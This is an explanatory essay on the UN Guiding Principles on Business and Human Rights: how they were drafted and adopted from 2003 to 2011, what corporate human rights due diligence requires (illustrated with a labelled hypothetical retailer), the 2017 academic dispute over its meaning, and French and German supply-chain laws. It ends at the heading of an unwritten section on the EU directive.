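# The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the idea of human rights due diligence

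## How the UN came to adopt the Guiding Principles, 2003–2011

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles on how governments and companies should prevent business activity from harming people's rights and remedy any harm that occurs. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor of international affairs, drafted them as Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body on human rights, endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They are soft law, which means that states have agreed to them but they are not legally binding in themselves. Their best-known element is human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company assesses its impacts on people's rights, acts on the findings, tracks the results and communicates them.

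The Guiding Principles respond to an old problem in international law. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, and those states must both respect people's rights and protect them against abuse by others, including companies. It was much harder to say what a company itself owed to a garment worker in a supplier's factory, or to villagers whom a mine's guards had beaten. The company had to obey local law, but that law might be weak or unenforced. *Protect, Respect and Remedy* (Ruggie, 2008) explained how company law made matters worse. Courts treat a parent company and its subsidiary as separate legal persons, so the parent is generally not liable for the subsidiary's wrongs, even when it owns every share, unless it controls the subsidiary so closely that the subsidiary is merely its agent. Buying from a supplier counts as a deal between unrelated parties. The United Nations'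 *Interim report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2006) counted some 70,000 transnational firms operating under these rules, with roughly 700,000 subsidiaries and millions of suppliers. International standards for companies existed, including the guidelines of the OECD (the club of mostly rich economies) and the UN's own Global Compact, but they were voluntary.

### The Norms of 2003

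In August 2003 the UN Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a group of experts under the Commission on Human Rights (the Council's predecessor), tried to place duties on companies directly. Its *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (2003) has 23 articles in treaty-like language. Article 1 leaves "primary responsibility" for human rights with states, but obliges companies, within their "spheres of activity and influence", to promote, secure the fulfilment of, respect, ensure respect of and protect the same rights. Later articles cover subjects including war crimes, forced labour, wages, bribery, consumer protection and the environment. Companies would have had to write the Norms into their contracts with suppliers, accept periodic monitoring by the UN and other bodies, and provide reparation to people harmed by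 their failure to comply.

Business organisations opposed the draft. The International Organisation of Employers and the International Chamber of Commerce (IOE and ICC, 2004) jointly argued that putting it into effect would undermine human rights. Kinley and Chambers (2006), in *The UN Human Rights Norms for Corporations*, report that much of the alarm concerned liability for other people's acts. An aide at the Confederation of British Industry imagined a government responding violently to a demonstration against a company's product, protesters dying, and the company being seen as complicit. Human rights groups supported the draft. Amnesty International, in *Report of the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights* (2004), submitted a statement of support from 194 civil society organisations.

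Governments showed little support for the Norms. On 20 April 2004 the Commission adopted a decision on them without a vote. Its sponsors included the United Kingdom, Japan, Mexico, Ethiopia and South Africa (UN Commission on Human Rights, *Draft report of the Commission*, 2004). The Commission acknowledged "useful elements and ideas" in the text, but affirmed that it had never requested the document, that a draft proposal "had no legal standing", and that the Sub-Commission should not monitor anyone under it. ECOSOC, the Commission's parent body, repeated these points in *Responsibilities of transnational corporations and related business enterprises* (2004). The decision dealt with the draft's status and left open whether states should make such rules. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2005), reported growing interest in a UN statement of universal standards for business and suggested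 that the Commission look further at direct legal obligations.

The UN Commission on Human Rights instead chose a new process. Its resolution 2005/69, *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2005), asked the Secretary-General to appoint a special representative for two years. The representative was to clarify the standards that apply to companies and the role of states in regulating them, research the concepts of "complicity" and "sphere of influence", develop methods for human rights impact assessments (studies of how an activity affects people's rights), and compile best practices. The resolution does not mention the Norms. It passed by 49 votes to 3, with 1 abstention. Kinley and Chambers record that the United States complained of an "anti-business agenda" at the UN and Australia objected on similar grounds, while South Africa voted no because the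 resolution did not go far enough.

Secretary-General Kofi Annan gave the post to Ruggie, his former adviser on strategic planning, in July 2005. In *Presentation of Report to United Nations Human Rights Council*, Ruggie (2008) recalled that after his appointment a delegate from a developing country told him there had been a "train-wreck" and that his job was to get the train back on track.

### Ruggie's case against the Norms

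Ruggie found that he could hardly discuss standards with anyone without reopening the quarrel over the Norms, so he devoted fourteen paragraphs to them in his February 2006 interim report to the United Nations. He began with two claims that had been made about the Norms: that they merely restated international law that already applied to business, and that they were the first international initiative of their kind that was not voluntary, and so in some sense bound companies directly. Taken literally, he argued, these claims could not both be true. No generally accepted principle of international law bound companies directly, with the possible exception of certain war crimes and crimes against humanity, so a text full of direct duties for companies would be new law rather than a restatement. In his view, the drafters had taken instruments written for states and decided to "simply assert" that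 many of the provisions now bound companies too.

Ruggie supported the premise with a survey of existing law. Treaties on discrimination, corruption and labour imposed duties on states, including the duty to stop private actors from violating rights. Much of the case law on companies came from the Alien Tort Claims Act, a US statute of 1789 that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of customary international law. He counted 36 such cases involving companies. Courts had dismissed 20, the parties had settled 3, and no plaintiff had yet won a judgment.

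The argument holds, but it applies only to what the law was in 2006. Ruggie granted that direct duties for companies might be desirable where governments cannot or will not act, and that no conceptual barrier stops states from creating them. Kinley and Chambers accepted that the Norms were an imperfect draft without direct legal force, but defended them as a viable first step towards an international legal framework for companies, possibly a treaty.

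Ruggie's other objection was to how the Norms divided duties between states and companies. He wrote that companies are specialised organs of society with an economic function, and that their responsibilities should reflect that function. The Norms gave companies nearly the full range of state duties, including some from instruments that not all states had ratified. Only the phrase "spheres of influence" separated companies' duties from those of states, and he could find no legal definition of it in the Norms, their commentary or the case law. He expected duties to shift to whoever had the capacity to carry them out. Where a government was unable or unwilling to act, its duties would pass to a company, which citizens cannot vote out, and both would have strong incentives to game the arrangement. As an example, he cited the legal scholar Philip Alston, who had asked whether Shell's sphere of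 influence in the Niger Delta did not cover everything from health to free speech and due process.

Human rights groups objected within weeks. In March 2006, FIDH, the International Federation for Human Rights, sent Ruggie a position paper accusing him of holding that human rights law binds only states, although international criminal law already binds individuals. FIDH also denied that the Norms made companies "co-equal" with governments. In *Comment on FIDH Position Paper*, Ruggie (2006) replied that his report had noted the developments in criminal law, and that FIDH was describing what the drafters intended, whereas he was concerned with what would follow if anyone applied the text. He added that building his mandate on the Norms would mean building on "the analytical equivalent of quicksand", and that neither governments nor business had shown any interest in doing so.

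FIDH was right about the wording, since Article 1 reserves the primary responsibility to states. But the article uses the same five verbs for companies as for states, and the only limit a court would find on companies' lesser duty is their sphere of influence, which is undefined.

ESCR-Net's *Joint NGO Letter in response to the interim report* (2006), written in May by a broader group of organisations, spent little time defending the Norms themselves. It called for universal standards that would identify companies' direct obligations, urged Ruggie to consider "what the law should be", and warned him against consensus at the "lowest common denominator". The organisations and Ruggie disagreed about the purpose of his mandate. Ruggie had told FIDH that he did not read it as a search for new ways to regulate transnational corporations. He meant to advocate whatever worked best in people's daily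 lives, an approach he called "principled pragmatism". In 2006 neither side had the evidence to settle whether an approach without binding rules would work best.

### The 2008 Framework

Ruggie's own scheme, "Protect, Respect and Remedy", followed in April 2008. He traced the problem to "governance gaps created by globalization", meaning the distance between the reach of economic actors and societies' capacity to manage the harm they do. More than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties, for example, allowed foreign investors to take a host state to binding arbitration, even over social legislation that applied equally to domestic firms. A European mining company had recently challenged South Africa's black economic empowerment laws in this way. Poorer host states might lack the means to enforce their laws against a large firm, or might fear losing its investment. Home states hesitated to regulate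 their firms' conduct abroad, partly because the firms might relocate.

The evidence for this diagnosis is good for the worst cases. In 2006 Ruggie surveyed 65 NGO reports of abuse, covering 27 countries. Nearly two thirds of the countries were in conflict or had recently emerged from it, and all but two scored below the world average on a World Bank index of the rule of law. Oil, gas and mining accounted for two thirds of the reports. Ruggie cautioned that campaigners pick egregious cases. A larger study for the 2008 report confirmed the pattern but also found harm well outside such countries.

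The Framework has three pillars:

- **Protect.** States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, regulation and adjudication.
- **Respect.** Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights: to avoid infringing people's rights, and to address the harms they are involved in.
- **Remedy.** People whom business has harmed need better access to remedy, through courts and through other complaint procedures.

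The change from "duty" to "responsibility" is deliberate. A company's responsibility rests on what society expects of it, beyond what national law requires, and applies whether or not the state fulfills its own duty. Ruggie added that a company cannot make up for harm by doing good elsewhere, so funding a school does not offset poisoning a river.

The responsibility covers all internationally recognised rights. Much of the debate over the Norms had been about which rights to list. Ruggie objected that the Norms attached vague and sweeping duties to a limited list of rights, when companies needed precise responsibilities in relation to every right. His evidence came from the larger study, in which researchers coded 320 cases of alleged abuse for the rights at stake. The cases came from all regions and sectors, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had posted them on its website between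 February 2005 and December 2007. The allegations involved labour rights, but also the rights to a fair trial, privacy, education, political life and freedom of movement. Ruggie concluded that there were few if any rights that business could not affect, so any short list would eventually omit a right that mattered. The cases were allegations, and their count does not show how often each kind of abuse occurs, but the argument against a limited list depends on the range of rights involved.

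Ruggie also dropped "sphere of influence" as a basis for responsibility. The Global Compact had introduced the phrase to describe concentric circles, with a company's own operations at the centre, then suppliers, then the community, and responsibility fading towards the edge. He kept it as a metaphor that might help managers think, but argued that it failed as a test of responsibility because "influence" covers both impact, the harm that a company's activities or relationships cause, and leverage, its ability to change the conduct of someone else who is causing harm. The responsibility to respect always covers impact, but it covers leverage only in some circumstances. Holding a company responsible wherever it has leverage would assume that "can implies ought" and make the company answerable for abuses in which it had no part. It would also invite governments to neglect their own duties in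 the hope that public pressure would make a company step in. Distance is a poor guide as well, since a firm can harm people far away, as he noted of internet service providers and their users' privacy. He argued that responsibility should instead depend on the actual and potential impact of a company's activities and of the relationships connected to them.

Ruggie observed that most companies could not say whether they were respecting human rights because they had no system for finding out. Many countries already required companies by law to have information and control systems for assessing and managing financial and related risks, so he proposed a comparable process for human rights that would look familiar to the people who had to run it. He called it due diligence, a term businesses already used, and outlined four parts: a policy, impact assessments, integration of the findings across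 the company, and tracking of performance. Basing the process on risk management made it hard for managers who had resisted the Norms to call it alien to business. One difficulty is that financial controls protect the company, whereas human rights due diligence has to look for risks to other people, including those that would never cost the company anything.

Ruggie's only recommendation to the Human Rights Council was that it support the Framework. In June 2008 the Council unanimously welcomed the Framework and extended his mandate to 2011 so that he could "operationalize" it, meaning turn its three pillars into practical recommendations.

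### Drafting and endorsement, 2008–2011

The drafting was unusually consultative, and *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) gives the figures. Between the start of the mandate in 2005 and January 2011, Ruggie and his team held 47 international consultations and visited business operations and their neighbours in more than 20 countries. Ten companies tested the due diligence provisions internally, and corporate lawyers with expertise in over 40 jurisdictions discussed them in detail. Pilot projects in five sectors, each in a different country, tested the criteria for complaint procedures. Ruggie discussed an outline with governments, business and civil society in separate sessions in October 2010, then posted a full draft online for comment from 22 November to 31 January. The site drew 3,576 visitors from 120 countries and territories, and he received about 100 written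 submissions directly. The company trials could show that a firm was able to follow the due diligence steps, but not that the steps reduced harm.

Disagreement remained after consultation. In January 2011 Williamson reported in the Financial Times that leading rights groups thought the draft could undermine the protection of human rights (*Rights groups slam UN plan for multinationals*, 2011). Ruggie retorted in a letter, posted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that these same organisations kept telling the world there were no global standards in the field, and that they used his Framework constantly (*Letter to the Editor, Financial Times*, 2011). The children's rights network CRIN recalled telling him that month that the draft gave no meaningful direction on children, who are especially vulnerable to abuse and least able to draw attention to it (*Council endorses Business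 and Human Rights Guiding Principles amidst criticism from NGOs*).

Ruggie presented the final text to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2011, remarking that "multilateralism works" (Ruggie 2011, *Presentation of Report to United Nations Human Rights Council*). On 16 June the Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in resolution 17/4, *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2011). Argentina, India, Nigeria, Norway and Russia put the resolution forward, and 38 other states co-sponsored it, including the United States and Australia, two of the three states that had voted against creating Ruggie's mandate in 2005.

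The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that no member insisted on one. People often call this a unanimous endorsement, but a state could let the text through while disliking parts of it. UN Geneva's *Council Establishes Working Group on Human Rights and Transnational Corporations* records at least two states doing roughly that. Ecuador, later a sponsor of treaty negotiations, complained that the Guiding Principles were mere guidance, that binding measures were necessary, and that people harmed by transnational corporations would have no complaint mechanism, but it said that it would not stand in the way of consensus. The United Kingdom co-sponsored the resolution but did not accept that states have a general duty to protect under international law, which is the premise of the Framework's first pillar and one that Ruggie had called well established. The European Union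 and Japan worried about the cost of the follow-up. The consensus therefore reflected real political support for the text but much less agreement on the underlying law.

Human rights groups that week mainly criticised the plans for follow-up. The resolution created a Working Group of five independent experts and an annual Forum for governments, companies and civil society. On 15 June, five organisations objected to the draft resolution in a joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Council* (2011). They called the Guiding Principles incomplete and wanted the experts to examine allegations of abuse and evaluate gaps in legal protection. On 16 June, after the resolution was adopted, Human Rights Watch (2011) said that the Council had "endorsed the status quo", in which companies are encouraged but not obliged to respect human rights. It pointed out that the final text still did not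 refer to the established human right to an effective remedy, and contrasted the outcome with the binding treaty on domestic workers that the International Labour Organization had adopted the same day.

The critics were correct on the main point, that the resolution gave nobody the task of judging whether a particular company had lived up to the Guiding Principles. But Human Rights Watch somewhat understated the Working Group's role when it described it as promotion, dissemination and recommendations on remedies. The resolution also allowed the group's experts to visit countries, receive information from rights-holders (the people whose rights are at stake) and advise on legislation.

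The two camps disagreed even about what the Council had produced. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) announced a "global standard" in *New Guiding Principles on Business and human rights* (2011), while Human Rights Watch denied that the text set one. In March, before the June criticism, Ruggie had written in the report that carried the Guiding Principles that endorsement would not end the problems of business and human rights. He said it would mark "the end of the beginning" by creating a common platform for later progress, without closing off other promising developments. Norway repeated the point when it introduced the resolution, and the sponsors wrote it into paragraph 4, which leaves room for "further enhancement of standards".

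## What human rights due diligence requires of a company

Principles 11 to 24 cover companies and use the word "should", while the principles on governments' basic legal duties use "must". Under Principle 15, a company needs a policy commitment, a human rights due diligence process, and a way to remedy harm in order to meet its responsibility to respect human rights. In the 2008 Framework, the policy was the first part of due diligence. Ruggie moved it to Principle 16, which calls for a public statement approved at the top of the company, and added communication as the last step of due diligence.

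The UN guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), usually called the Interpretive Guide, explains these principles in 89 questions and answers without adding to them. The UN's human rights office worked with Ruggie on the guide.

An invented clothing retailer can serve as an example. Its three problems follow cases in the guide, but all the figures are made up.

- **Warehouse.** In the retailer's own warehouse, 40 workers clean returned clothes with a solvent. They have no gloves, and the solvent gives them rashes that heal within weeks.
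- **Overtime.** The retailer's buyers often change a design days before delivery without moving the deadline or raising the price. To finish in time, a supplier forces 1,200 sewing workers to do overtime, some of it unpaid.
- **Embroidery.** Another supplier passes embroidery on to families, and 60 children, some only nine years old, do it at home instead of going to school. The contract forbids this, and the retailer put no pressure on the supplier's prices or deadlines.

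### The process, from Principle 17 to Principle 21

Under Principle 17, due diligence covers harm that a company may cause or contribute to through its own activities, and harm directly linked to its operations, products or services by a business relationship. These relationships include those with partners, state bodies and suppliers several steps down the supply chain. A company may make due diligence part of its ordinary risk management, provided that it also looks for risks to people, as in the embroidery case, which might never show up in the retailer's accounts. The United Nations also rules out weighing the cost of preventing harm against the cost of being held to account for it.

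A company needs to examine its suppliers only for harm they may do in connection with its own business. If it has too many suppliers to examine each one, it should find the areas where the risk is greatest and start there. For the retailer, these might be hand embroidery and regions with weak labour inspection. Small companies can use simpler procedures, but the possible harm matters more than their size. The guide's example is a trader with fewer than ten staff who buys minerals from a conflict area and needs procedures that match that risk. Due diligence should begin early, since the terms of a contract can determine how much a company is able to change later. It should continue as the business and its surroundings change.

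Under Principle 18, a company assesses the human rights situation before it starts an activity. It identifies who may be affected, lists the rights concerned, and works out how its plans and business relationships could harm those people. It should draw on internal or external human rights expertise and hold "meaningful consultation" with the people who may be affected. The guide recommends consulting them because managers may not recognize the harm themselves. Managers may think a change in factory shifts is harmless even though it leaves mothers without childcare, or may offer cash for unfarmed land that an indigenous community values for religious reasons. If a company cannot consult people directly, it should turn to independent experts, including local human rights defenders.

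A single human rights impact assessment will rarely be enough. Under the commentary to Principle 18, a company should assess its impacts again before a new activity or relationship, before major decisions such as entering a market or launching a product, when conditions change (for example, when social tension rises), and periodically in between.

Under Principle 19, a company should act on its findings. It should give responsibility to people at the right level, and its budgets, decisions and oversight should allow them to respond. In a large firm, the staff who discover a problem seldom control its source. The retailer's human rights team may find the forced overtime, but only the buyers can stop the last-minute order changes that cause it, and they will probably keep making those changes if their bonuses depend on speed and price.

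Under Principle 20, the company tracks whether its response worked, using numbers, qualitative evidence, and feedback from people inside and outside the firm, including those affected. Numbers alone can mislead: if complaints about overtime fall by half, the supplier may have cut the overtime, or workers may have lost faith in the complaints system or become afraid to use it. After a significant harm, the guide recommends tracing the root cause, which in this case would lead back to the retailer's own buying department.

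Under Principle 21, every company should be ready to explain how it deals with its impacts, especially when affected people or their representatives raise concerns. A company whose business carries risks of severe harm should report formally. What a company publishes should let readers judge whether its response was adequate, without endangering anyone or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality. The retailer should therefore report on child labour in its supply chain, and it should warn the warehouse workers about the solvent at once, without waiting for them to ask. It need not publish every problem it finds. Independent verification "can strengthen" a report but is not required, so the company largely decides what outsiders learn.

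### Cause, contribute, directly linked

What counts as appropriate action depends on how the company is involved. Principles 13, 19 and 22 together supply the rule.

A company that **causes** or may cause harm should stop or prevent it. A company that **contributes** to harm should end its contribution, then use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm as far as possible. In both cases, it should provide for remediation or cooperate in it. Remediation can mean an apology, compensation, rehabilitation, reinstatement or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. If a supplier is mainly responsible and is already remedying the harm through a legitimate state process, the company should normally support that process instead of starting its own.

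When harm is only **directly linked** to a company's operations, products or services through a business relationship, the company should still try to prevent or reduce it. It does not have to provide remediation, but it may choose to help.

The boundary between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it therefore matters a great deal to the people harmed. In the guide's example of a supplier that uses child labour, the retailer is merely linked to the harm if the supplier acted "without any intended or unintended pressure" from it. If the retailer had pushed the embroidery price so low that the supplier could meet it only by using unpaid children, the retailer would be contributing and would owe the children a remedy. The commentary to Principle 13 also counts omissions as activities, which suggests that a company that knows of such harm and does nothing could also be contributing,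 though the text does not say when.

Leverage can come from contract terms, from the share of a supplier's sales that the company buys, from the promise of future orders, or from the company's ability to bring in other buyers or the government. A company should use the leverage it has and, if it has none, try to build it, for example by training the supplier or joining forces with other customers. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself harm people.

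The United Nations guide sets this out as a grid of leverage against the importance of the relationship. A relationship is "crucial" if it provides something essential for which no reasonable alternative exists. If a company has leverage but its efforts fail, and the relationship is not crucial, the guide says it should "take steps to end the relationship", which is firmer than the Principle. A company may stay in a crucial relationship, but it must be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm and accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change.

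Suppose the retailer buys 30 per cent of the embroidery supplier's output and could find the same work elsewhere. It has leverage and the relationship is not crucial, so it should press the supplier to move the embroidery into workshops that employ adults and are open to inspectors. If the supplier refuses, the retailer should prepare to leave, but first it has to consider how the families would support themselves, because an abrupt exit could push the children into worse work.

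### Which harm comes first

A company should address all its impacts. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address them all at once should start with the most severe, or with those that would become impossible to repair if it delayed. Under Principle 14, severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (the limits on restoring people to a position at least equivalent to their previous one). An impact can be severe on any one of these grounds alone. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can restore people to such a position.

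| Impact (invented figures) | Involvement | Severity | Response due | Remediation owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children embroidering at home (60) | Directly linked | First: grave, and lost schooling is hard to restore | Use leverage on the supplier; consider leaving if that fails | No, though the retailer may help |
| Forced overtime (1,200 workers) | Contributes | Second: serious and widespread, but back pay can repair part of it | Stop late changes or adjust deadlines and prices; press the supplier to end forced overtime | Yes, for its contribution |
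| Solvent rashes (40 workers) | Causes | Third: minor, few people, heals | Provide gloves or change the solvent | Yes |

Severity determines which harm the retailer addresses first, even though it is least responsible for the worst harm and most responsible for the mildest. Its involvement in each harm determines what kind of action it takes. The retailer has to rank harms only when it cannot address them all at once, so the warehouse workers do not have to wait for their gloves.

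The ranking of the top two is debatable. The overtime affects twenty times as many people as the embroidery, and the Guiding Principles give no formula for weighing the number of people affected against the gravity of the harm. The guide recommends asking the people at risk where possible.

Conventional risk assessment multiplies probability by severity. Suppose the retailer has not yet found the children but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that they are there. With invented severity scores of 10 for child labour and 1 for rashes, the child labour gets 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the rashes, which are certain, get 1 × 1 = 1, so the rashes would come first. The United Nations rejects this method and holds that a low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe risk lower priority. Probability may still help a company decide which risks to address first in some circumstances, but whether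 it may put off a risk depends above all on whether anyone could repair the harm afterwards.

Ranking risks by severity before likelihood corrects a bias, since a company that multiplies the two can always justify ignoring rare disasters. But the guide does not specify how unlikely a risk must be before a company may set it aside. On a literal reading, almost any conceivable catastrophe would outrank an ordinary harm that is happening now.

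### The 2017 dispute over what "due diligence" means

A company could do everything in Principles 17 to 21 and still hurt someone. A 2017 exchange in the European Journal of International Law was largely about whether such a company has met its responsibility.

*The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles on Business*, by the legal scholars Bonnitcha and McCorquodale, argues that the Guiding Principles use "due diligence" in two senses without explaining how they relate. To business people, due diligence is a process for finding and managing risks, such as the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a firm. To human rights lawyers, it is a standard of conduct, the care that a reasonable person would take, and whoever meets it is not at fault. This second sense goes back to Roman law, which measured care against that of a prudent head of household. In international human rights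 law, the standard mainly applies to a state's duties when private parties do harm. A state that violates rights through its own agents cannot normally excuse itself by showing that it was careful.

Principles 17 to 21 describe due diligence as a process. Yet Ruggie's introduction to the 2011 text says companies should "act with due diligence to avoid infringing on the rights of others", which sounds like a standard of conduct. If it is, a careful company that does harm through bad luck has not breached the standard and may owe nothing. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale also worried that firms would mistake the process for the whole responsibility. They cited a 2012 manual from the oil and gas association IPIECA, which described due diligence as good industry practice and did not mention the responsibility to provide a remedy.

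Their solution was to divide the responsibility, so that a company answers for its own adverse impacts regardless of fault but need only take reasonable care over harm done by third parties. They pointed to Principle 13, under which companies should "avoid" causing or contributing to harm but only "seek to prevent" harm directly linked to them, and to Principle 22, which makes no exception for careful companies. They also argued that the evidence of how careful a company was is usually in its own files, so the victims of a disaster like the chemical leak at Bhopal in India should not have to prove that the plant's owner neglected its safety systems.

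Ruggie and Sherman, a former senior legal adviser to Ruggie's mandate, rejected both the criticism and the proposed solution in a reply under the same title (Ruggie and Sherman, 2017). They wrote that the corporate responsibility rests on a social norm, that the Guiding Principles define due diligence for themselves, and that a legal model made for states does not belong in them. There are three kinds of involvement, not two, and the remedy a company owes depends on its involvement, not on whether it carried out due diligence. They argued that under the rival rule, a company that had done its due diligence but failed to foresee the harm "would have no remediation responsibilities". The abstract of the reply (Ruggie, 2017) makes the milder claim that transnational companies would have "fewer remedial responsibilities".

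In *A rejoinder to John Gerard Ruggie & John F. Sherman, III*, Bonnitcha and McCorquodale (2017) responded on whether a concept's meaning elsewhere helps in interpreting the Guiding Principles, how far responsibility for "contributing" extends, and what they called the "mischaracterization of our central argument".

They were right on that last point. Their article holds that a company must remedy all its own adverse impacts, including those it could not have foreseen, and Ruggie and Sherman report this correctly earlier in the same reply. The two sides agree about harm that a company itself causes.

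The objection is stronger where a company contributes to harm. The supplier's managers impose the forced overtime, so separating "own" from "third-party" harm could excuse a careful retailer from providing a remedy, contrary to Principle 22. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale probably did not intend this, since they place the half of Principle 13 on contributing to harm on the no-fault side, but their two labels make the case easy to miss. The objection fails for directly linked harm. Principle 22's commentary requires no remediation there, however careless the company was. Ruggie and Sherman read the rival rule as requiring careless companies to provide a remedy in such cases, which would expand their duties.

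The complaint about mixed meanings also stands. Ruggie and Sherman conceded that the wording of a 2009 report, which quoted a law dictionary's definition, "may have been infelicitous", but the meanings remained mixed. The Interpretive Guide defines due diligence as a measure of prudence and, in the next sentence, as a management process that a "reasonable and prudent enterprise" needs. Ruggie and Sherman also cite a dictionary definition about the care a reasonable person takes, and say that the Guiding Principles change what counts as reasonable. They are right, however, that the law of states isn't needed to settle the question of remedy, because Principles 13 and 22 already settle it.

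Even a careful company must therefore help to put right any harm it causes. According to the United Nations guide, a company that causes or contributes to harm and then fails to enable remediation cannot, "by definition", have met its responsibility. If the retailer buys good gloves and the solvent soaks through them anyway, it still owes the workers treatment and any lost pay. For the embroidery, by contrast, the text may call for only serious and continuing effort, even if the supplier is slow to change.

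Principle 22 is weaker in practice than it looks, because it applies where companies "identify" that they have caused or contributed to harm. The guide confirms that it covers only cases where the company itself recognises its part. A retailer that denies any connection between its late orders and the overtime can leave the workers to seek a remedy from a court or another complaints body.

Legal liability is a separate question, which national law decides. Principle 17's commentary says that due diligence should help a company answer legal claims by showing that it took every reasonable step, but that the company should not assume this will "automatically and fully absolve" it of liability. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human rights and environmental due diligence as a standard of care* explains that where the law treats due diligence as a standard of care, liability depends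 on whether the company's steps were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company is not automatically liable because harm occurred, nor automatically cleared by box-ticking. The retailer could therefore win a lawsuit over the rashes because its precautions were reasonable, and still owe the workers a remedy under Principle 22.

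## From voluntary standard to law, 2011–2026

The Guiding Principles had begun to spread before the Human Rights Council endorsed them. On 25 May 2011, three weeks before the endorsement, governments adopted a revision of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The revision added a human rights chapter based on Ruggie's Framework and extended due diligence to other subjects, including labour, the environment and bribery, but not tax or competition.

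The OECD Guidelines are voluntary for companies, but each government that adheres to them must run a National Contact Point, an office that takes complaints about particular companies. These offices partly fill the gap that human rights groups complained about in June 2011. A contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot make a company take part or pay compensation.

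In 2018 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, which sets out six steps for companies in any sector. The first step concerns policy, the next four correspond to Principles 18 to 21, and the last concerns remediation. The EU later based its directive on these six steps.

### How many companies did it voluntarily

Germany tested whether guidance alone would lead companies to adopt due diligence. Its 2016 national action plan set a target that at least half of companies with more than 500 employees should have due diligence in place by 2020, and the governing parties agreed in 2018 to legislate if companies fell short. For the final survey, in 2020, consultants wrote to about 2,250 companies and got 455 usable answers. Between 13 and 17 per cent of companies met the requirements, and another 10 to 12 per cent were on the way to meeting them. Companies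 that already do due diligence were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may have been lower.

The European Commission's 2020 study of due diligence in supply chains produced a higher figure. Of the 334 businesses that responded, 37 per cent said they carried out due diligence covering all human rights and environmental impacts, and another 33 per cent said they did so in certain areas. These businesses chose to take part and reported on their own practices, whereas the German consultants checked answers against a list of criteria, which may explain much of the difference.

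The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark has researchers score large companies on what they publish, instead of asking the companies to assess themselves. In its 2020 edition, which covered about 230 companies, nearly half scored zero on every due diligence indicator. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of due diligence, so a company may have done good work without publishing it. A company with a high score may have written good documents while conditions in its suppliers' factories stayed the same.

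None of the three measured how much harm companies avoided, but they do support the narrower conclusion that, years after 2011, most large companies could not show that they followed the process. This was the main argument for making the process compulsory.

### France and Germany

France legislated first, with its duty of vigilance law of March 2017. The law covers companies that, together with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a vigilance plan with a map of its risks, procedures for assessing subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to prevent serious harm, a system for raising alerts, and a way to monitor whether the measures work. These requirements are close to Principles 18 to 21. The law leaves out smaller companies, less serious harm, and suppliers with which the group has no established commercial relationship.

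No regulator enforces the French law. Anyone with a legal interest, such as a trade union, can give a company formal notice and, after three months, ask a court to order it to comply. People harmed can also sue for damages, but they have to prove that a proper plan would have prevented the harm. Parliament had included fines of up to €10 million, which the Constitutional Council struck out because the law defined the offence too vaguely.

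A Paris court gave the first judgment on the substance of a plan in December 2023, ordering the postal group La Poste to redo its risk map and base its supplier checks on it. The court declined to order particular safety measures, leaving that choice to the company. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025.

Germany's supply chain act of 2021 relies on a regulator instead. The act came into force on 1 January 2023, according to the government's bill to amend it, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025). It first covered companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and from 2024 those with at least 1,000. They must analyse risks every year, prevent and remedy violations, run a complaints procedure, check that their measures work, and report.

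The act departs from Principle 17 mainly by limiting how far down the supply chain a company must routinely look. A company must examine its own operations and its direct suppliers, but it has to look further only when it has concrete indications of a violation there. A clothing retailer, for example, must check the factory that sews its shirts but can ignore the cotton farm until it receives a report of forced labour there. This is a large omission because the worst abuses are often at the far end of the chain. The act also covers only a short list of risks, the kind of list Ruggie had warned against in 2008. KPMG Law's *Supply Chain Act reporting obligation no longer applies, sanctions reduced* names child and forced labour, workplace safety, freedom of association and unlawful eviction among these risks, and notes that the EU directive adds others, such as torture and threats to privacy.

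The regulator, BAFA, can impose fines, which can reach 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for the largest companies. Heavily fined companies can also lose access to public contracts. A breach of the act does not in itself give victims a claim for damages.

Enforcement has since weakened. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026), the economy ministry told BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations, and BAFA switched off the online form for annual reports in November. The amending bill would abolish the reports and cut the number of offences. *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*, published by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), stresses that the basic duties remain. The bill before the Bundestag still allows fines for companies without a complaints procedure, and it backdates several changes to January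 2023. In July 2026 the governing coalition went further and decided to confine the act to a few large companies, about 150 according to van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026). ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported in August that the ministry was systematically weakening BAFA's checks.

### The EU directive and how it shrank

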